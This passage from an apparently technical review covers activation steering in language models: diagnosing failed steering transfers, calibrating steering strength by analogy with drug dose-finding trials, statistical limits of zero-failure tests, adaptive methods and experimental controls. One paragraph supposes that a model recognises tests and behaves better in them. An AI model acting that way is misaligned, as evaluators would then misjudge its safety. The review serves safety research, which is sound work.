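Ong and colleagues use only unsteered text to estimate how steering changes activations a few layers later, then apply a probe for each behaviour to the estimated change. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged. It could help researchers decide what to test first, though roughly a quarter to a third of these predictions would be wrong.

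Developers may be able to remove part of the safety cost of steering. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector does not fully restore safety. The paper instead describes training a second direction to capture the harmful part of the vector, then removing that direction while trying to keep the useful effect.

Prompting remains a strong alternative to activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In both, any activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a prompt written for the purpose also caused more side effects overall. Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. With prompts in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but responses became less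 fluent and less relevant.

### What kind of failure is it?

When a method fails on another model, what to try next depends on why it failed. Most failures fit one of four types, though a model can have more than one at once.

| Type of failure | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Try a wide range of strengths at the same layer | The effect appears at another strength |
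| Wrong layer | Repeat the range of strengths at other layers | The effect appears only at another layer |
| Wrong direction | Reverse the vector, then train one directly to produce the behaviour | The reversed or trained vector works where the original did not |
| Missing mechanism | Check for the internal pattern the method relies on, and prompt for the behaviour | The pattern is absent, or even prompting fails |

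Testing whether an intervention was applied at the wrong strength requires measuring its effect across a range of strengths, because the effect may rise and then fall as strength increases. Results from a single strength can be misleading, as they were in Pinto's comparison of agents with ordinary chat.

Researchers have to tune the intervention's strength again at each layer because the residual stream's norm differs between layers. Otherwise, they could blame the layer for a failure caused by the wrong strength. Choosing the best combination of layer and strength on one set of prompts and testing it on another also guards against picking one that did well by chance.

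When a difference-of-means vector fails to steer a model, training a vector at the same layer helps show whether the original vector had the wrong direction or the model lacks the mechanism. If the trained vector works, the model can be steered at that layer, and the original vector was the problem. The trained vector needs testing across its own range of strengths and checking for side effects, because training can find a vector that only imitates the behaviour's wording.

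A missing mechanism is the hardest explanation to establish, because an untested vector might still work. The DoLa study is the clearest example because Da Silva and colleagues looked directly for the gradual build-up of knowledge and did not find it. Prompting also provides evidence. If a prompt produces the behaviour but no vector does, the model has the ability, but adding a fixed vector may not be able to trigger it. If prompting also fails, the model may lack the ability.

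These tests leave the decline in Llama 2 unexplained. Ali and colleagues tried every layer, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to be the cause. They did not try a range of intervention strengths, so the larger models may have needed a stronger intervention.

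## How can the right dose be found for a new model?

The most reliable way to find a dose for a new model is to try several doses on it. Researchers can test a wide range of doses on a language model, whereas drug developers have to scale doses from animals because they cannot give people a wide range of untested doses. Bonás and colleagues generated about 6,400 responses to set the strength for each of their larger models, and the bad responses harmed nobody. A scaling rule therefore only has to supply a first dose that is close enough to keep the search short.

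Sometimes the first guess at a dose is very good. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steers models towards a particular tool. In all eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, steering went from failing to succeeding at a strength between 0.50 and 0.61. These estimates are rough, with 20 test pairs at each strength. Most smaller models needed a higher strength, and steering never worked on the smallest, Gemma 3 270M.

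Other methods need a much wider search. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used probe weights as steering vectors, which needed strengths more than 20 times smaller in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma-2-2B. Even measuring strength in a sensible unit does not remove the need to search. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales its vectors to each activation's norm but still tests eleven strengths from 0 to 1.

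### When direct testing falls short

Rare harms are the most obvious exception. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a few thousand test responses will probably contain no example of it at any intervention strength, so testers cannot use them to find the strength that prevents it.

When a model's weights are closed, outside researchers can only send it text. They cannot read its activations or add a vector to them, so only the developer can calibrate the dose.

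Testing agents takes a lot of computation because each task is a long series of responses and tool calls. Bonás and colleagues ran 400 such tasks per condition on their smaller models, but kept the strengths they had chosen on single responses. The best strength for an agent may be different, as Pinto found when comparing agents with ordinary chat. A reasonable compromise is to choose a strength on single responses, then try it and its neighbours on a small number of agent tasks.

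The right dose is hardest to find when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The unsteered model would look safer than it is, so a steering strength that seems sufficient in testing could be too weak in real use. Collecting more test responses would not correct this. Prompts taken from real use might help, but researchers would still have to check whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

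A safety intervention needs a minimum strength as well as a maximum. When researchers cannot test enough, reducing the strength by a safety factor, as drug developers do with doses, is therefore not necessarily cautious. Dividing a dose by ten is cautious in a first human trial because a dose that is too low usually does nothing. But a steering vector meant to prevent harmful actions fails to prevent them if it is too weak, so dividing its strength by ten could make the model more dangerous.

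### How drug trials raise the dose

Once a drug reaches people, developers usually raise the dose in steps. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, describe the most common procedure, called 3+3:

1. Give three patients the same dose.
2. If none of them has a severe side effect, move up to the next dose.
3. If one does, give the same dose to three more patients, and move up only if none of those three has one.
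4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, stop and choose the dose below.

The procedure is easy to follow but crude, since each decision uses only the results at the current dose. A dose that severely harms 30% of patients has about a 49% chance of passing. The procedure is still popular. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, found that 49% of the 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs they reviewed used it.

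The continual reassessment method, which 7% of those trials used in a modified form, learns from all the results so far. Before the trial, doctors choose an acceptable rate of severe side effects, often 20% to 35%, and estimate the rate at each dose. After each group of patients, a statistical model revises all the estimates at once. The next group receives the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the acceptable one. In a simple version, the model has one adjustable constant, a:

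revised rate at dose i = pᵢᵃ

Here pᵢ is the original estimate for dose i. Every estimate rises when a is below 1 and falls when a is above 1.

For steering, the source model's damage curve could provide the initial estimates. Suppose a developer accepts incoherent text in 5% of responses. Strength 4 produced incoherent text in 3% of the source's responses, the closest figure to 5%, so the developer starts there. The receiver then produces 10 incoherent responses out of 100. Solving 0.03ᵃ = 0.10 gives a ≈ 0.66, which changes the forecast for every strength.

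| Strength | Incoherent responses in the source | Revised estimate for the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% |
| 6 | 8% | 19% |
| 8 | 20% | 35% |

The developer would test strength 2 next. A single batch has corrected the forecast at all four strengths if the receiver's curve has roughly the same shape as the source's.

Wheeler and colleagues describe two real trials in which early forecasts were far off. In a leukaemia trial, three patients took the lowest of five doses without severe side effects, and the dose-finding model then recommended the highest. The investigators overruled it and used the third dose, and the trial eventually settled on the fourth. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, investigators used results in dogs to choose a safe starting dose of 10 ng/kg, which was 1% of the highest dose that dogs tolerated. The dose they finally recommended was 560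 times higher, at 5,600 ng/kg.

A more sophisticated method is not always more accurate. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with only three dose levels. The 3+3 procedure picked the right dose 46% of the time on average, while the continual reassessment method picked it 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the original estimates and group size. A source model that behaves very differently from the receiver could mislead a developer as poor original estimates can.

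### What to keep from these designs

Groups of three responses are far too small for testing steering strengths. If a strength breaks 20% of responses, the 3+3 procedure would still let it pass about 71% of the time. Batches of 100 or more are practical when responses are short, and can detect much lower rates of damage.

Researchers also don't need to start low in a sandbox. They should test a strength that is obviously too high, so that the limit lies between two measured points. Once an agent has real users or real tools, mistakes have consequences, so it still makes sense to increase the strength gradually and, as in many drug trials, not to skip untested doses.

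Both drug designs assume that harm rises with the dose and look for the highest tolerable one. Damage from steering fits that assumption, but the benefit often rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in 1.4 million steered responses from three models, covering 150 concepts. The highest tolerable strength may therefore be well above the best one.

Each test should use a fresh conversation, because steering can still affect a model after it stops. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered seven models with a vector for positive or negative feelings while the models processed text about one of two made-up zones. They then stopped steering and asked each model to choose a zone. In five models, the direction of the earlier steering clearly influenced the choice, even when the visible text was identical. The influence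 came from the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. A researcher who tested several strengths in one conversation could mistake the effect of an earlier strength for that of the current one.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants a model to ask for confirmation in 80% of cases before it deletes files, and will accept broken text in at most 5% of responses. (These figures and those below are invented.) In a pilot test, the model asks for confirmation in 5% of cases without steering. At steering strength 4, it asks in 27% of cases, and 2% of its responses are broken.

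A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, so two points are enough to draw it:

ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 at strength 0

ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99 at strength 4

slope = (−0.99 + 2.94)/4 ≈ 0.487

The model asks for confirmation half of the time when the log-odds reach zero, at a strength of 2.94/0.487 ≈ 6.0. This strength is the half-effect dose if the behaviour can rise from 0% to 100%. Asking 80% of the time corresponds to log-odds of 1.39 and requires a strength of (1.39 + 2.94)/0.487 ≈ 8.9.

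If the damage grows with the square of the strength α, it follows

damage = 0.02 × (α/4)²

and reaches the limit of 0.05 at α = 4√(0.05/0.02) ≈ 6.3. At that strength, the model would ask for confirmation in only about 53% of cases. At 8.9, it would do so in 80%, but about 10% of its responses would be broken, which is twice the limit. If the curves are right, the 80% target is out of reach. The developer would have to lower the target, accept more damage or look for a better vector or layer.

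Everything here depends on two pilot measurements. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for each result, assuming independent responses.

| Quantity | Estimate | With 100 responses per strength | With 1,000 responses per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength for 50% | 6.0 | 4.9 to 9.2 | 5.6 to 6.7 |
| Strength for 80% | 8.9 | 6.9 to 15 | 8.1 to 10 |
| Strength at the damage limit | 6.3 | 3.4 to 18 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

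With 100 responses, we cannot tell from the pilot whether the target is achievable. The damage estimate is based on only two broken responses, and the strength needed for 80% is more than twice the only steered strength tested. With 1,000 responses, the last two ranges barely touch, so the target is probably not achievable.

These ranges also assume that both curves have the right shape. If the benefit follows an inverted U, it might never reach 80%. A new batch at strength 6 would therefore be more useful than a larger one at strength 4. It would measure the behaviour close to the limit directly, and a surprising result would show that one of the curves is wrong.

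Fan and colleagues reduced the computation such searches need by training a classifier on activations from the first few tokens of a response. It predicts whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong, so the whole response doesn't have to be generated and judged. On new concepts, it had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and the three outcomes have equal weight. Searches guided by the classifier found nearly optimal strengths with a small fraction of the usual computation. The classifier may need labelled responses from a new model before it works on that model.

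### What zero failures can prove

A final test at the chosen strength may contain no failures at all, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, calls this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a rate of about 1% is still possible. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials.

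The number 3 applies only to 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula that works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the rule of three only for samples above 30, and asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. For a language model, this includes asking whether the judge can recognise the failure, because a judge that misses every subtle failure will report none of them, however many responses it reads.

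Trials also have to be independent, and repeated samples from the same prompt are not independent. When Bonás and colleagues were choosing a steering strength for Qwen3.5-9B, they saw no state-changing tool calls in 340 unsteered responses, so the rule would put the true rate below 0.9%. In their final test, the same unsteered model made harmful calls in 2.4% of 800 responses. The 340 responses came from only 17 scenarios, each in five languages with four samples. Counting each scenario as one trial gives an upper limit of about 16%, which much better reflects how little the 340 responses had established. The final test also used different scenarios, and no formula can correct for a test set that differs from later use.

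### Can the strength adjust itself?

Steering strength can vary from one token to the next. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory gives a reason to vary it, because it predicts that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. If a method found the right strength automatically, developers might not need to recalibrate the strength for each model.

Several methods adjust steering strength to the context. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when an activation already points towards the wanted behaviour, and can switch steering off for prompts unlike the examples used to build it. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) chooses from a fixed list of strengths at each token, using the largest one that keeps the KL divergence from the unsteered prediction below a limit. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*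 (2026) uses a small set of prompts and answers to learn how strength should depend on the context.

These methods still require researchers to choose how quickly the strength falls, set a limit on KL divergence or provide training examples. But some of these settings may transfer better than a coefficient does. A KL limit, for instance, has the same unit in every model.

Kang and Kim provide the best evidence that one setting can work for several models. Their method accepts a steered token only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its own most likely token. They used the same threshold and amplified attention to the instruction by the same factor in every model, and measured how often the models followed instructions.

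| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.6% | 83.5% |

All five models improved, the smallest only slightly. The method uses no steering vector, so the results may not apply to a translated vector, whose direction could be partly wrong.

The same kind of check could stop a safety intervention from working. Suppose that an unsteered model gives 90% probability to a token that begins a harmful tool call and 2% to one that begins a refusal. If steering makes the refusal the first choice, the check rejects it, because 2% is less than half of 90%. A KL limit can have a similar effect. When there are only two possible tokens, raising the probability of one from 40% to 60% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, while raising it from 1% to 99% produces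 4.5. A limit between these values would block the larger correction, which is needed when the model is most likely to misbehave. Anyone using an adaptive method for safety should test it on cases where the unsteered model strongly favours the harmful action.

Two simpler methods, which move activations to a target instead of adding a fixed amount, also limit damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient of 4 or more lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to 1,000, while the two target-based methods kept them at or below their normal length.

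Zhu and Zhu instead steer only a short span of tokens, starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the steering effect and did less damage to other abilities. The trade-off was competitive with that of two adaptive methods. But the best strength depends on the length of the span, so this approach also needs calibrating.

Adaptive methods can make one setting work for a wider range of prompts, and perhaps for several similar models. None of these results shows that a developer can skip testing the chosen setting on a new model.

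### Controls for a transfer claim

Even with a well-chosen strength, a study can be wrong about why a translated vector works. Five controls rule out the most likely alternatives.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Native vector, with its own tuned strength | Deriving a new vector works just as well |
| Random directions | Any push of that size has the same effect |
| Vectors from permuted (shuffled) labels | The effect does not depend on the behaviour the labels describe |
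| Capability tests | The behaviour changed because the model is damaged |
| A second judge | The result depends on one judge's errors |

Matching controls by length can be unfair. In Qwen3.5-9B, Bonás and colleagues found that random directions lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by 11 to 19 percentage points, while the native vector at the same length lowered it by only 3. Such controls are a poor comparison because a damaged model may fail to make a harmful call for unrelated reasons. Matching by KL divergence on unrelated prompts, as *SteerCheck* does, gives each direction a more comparable dose.

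Random directions are also a weak baseline, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to any given vector. *SteerCheck* compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions and 320 directions built from the same examples after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Cosine similarities with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.014 for the random directions and 0.58 for the swapped ones. No random direction matched the real vector's average effect, but four swapped directions exceeded it, all with cosine similarities above 0.80.

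A shuffled direction can work well because it is nearly the same as the real vector. Studies should report the cosine similarity between the two and use many shuffles, because a single shuffle can be very unrepresentative. When Bonás and colleagues added a shuffled direction that should have had little effect, harmful calls fell by 27.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, the opposite of the large rise in the 70-billion-parameter version.

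Judges also need to be checked on the receiver, because a judge that seems reliable on the source may be much less reliable on another model. Two of the judges used by Bonás and colleagues disagreed on 9% of sampled tool calls from Ministral-3-8B but 34% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Using a second language model as a judge can reveal disagreement, but only human labels can establish which judge is right. *SteerCheck* compared its automatic judge with three human raters, and the judge scored 0.56 out of 1 (macro-F1), too low to pass the calibration test.

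Negative results also need a control. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* recommends reporting the number of answers that changed at all alongside every effect, so that readers can spot a dose that was too weak.
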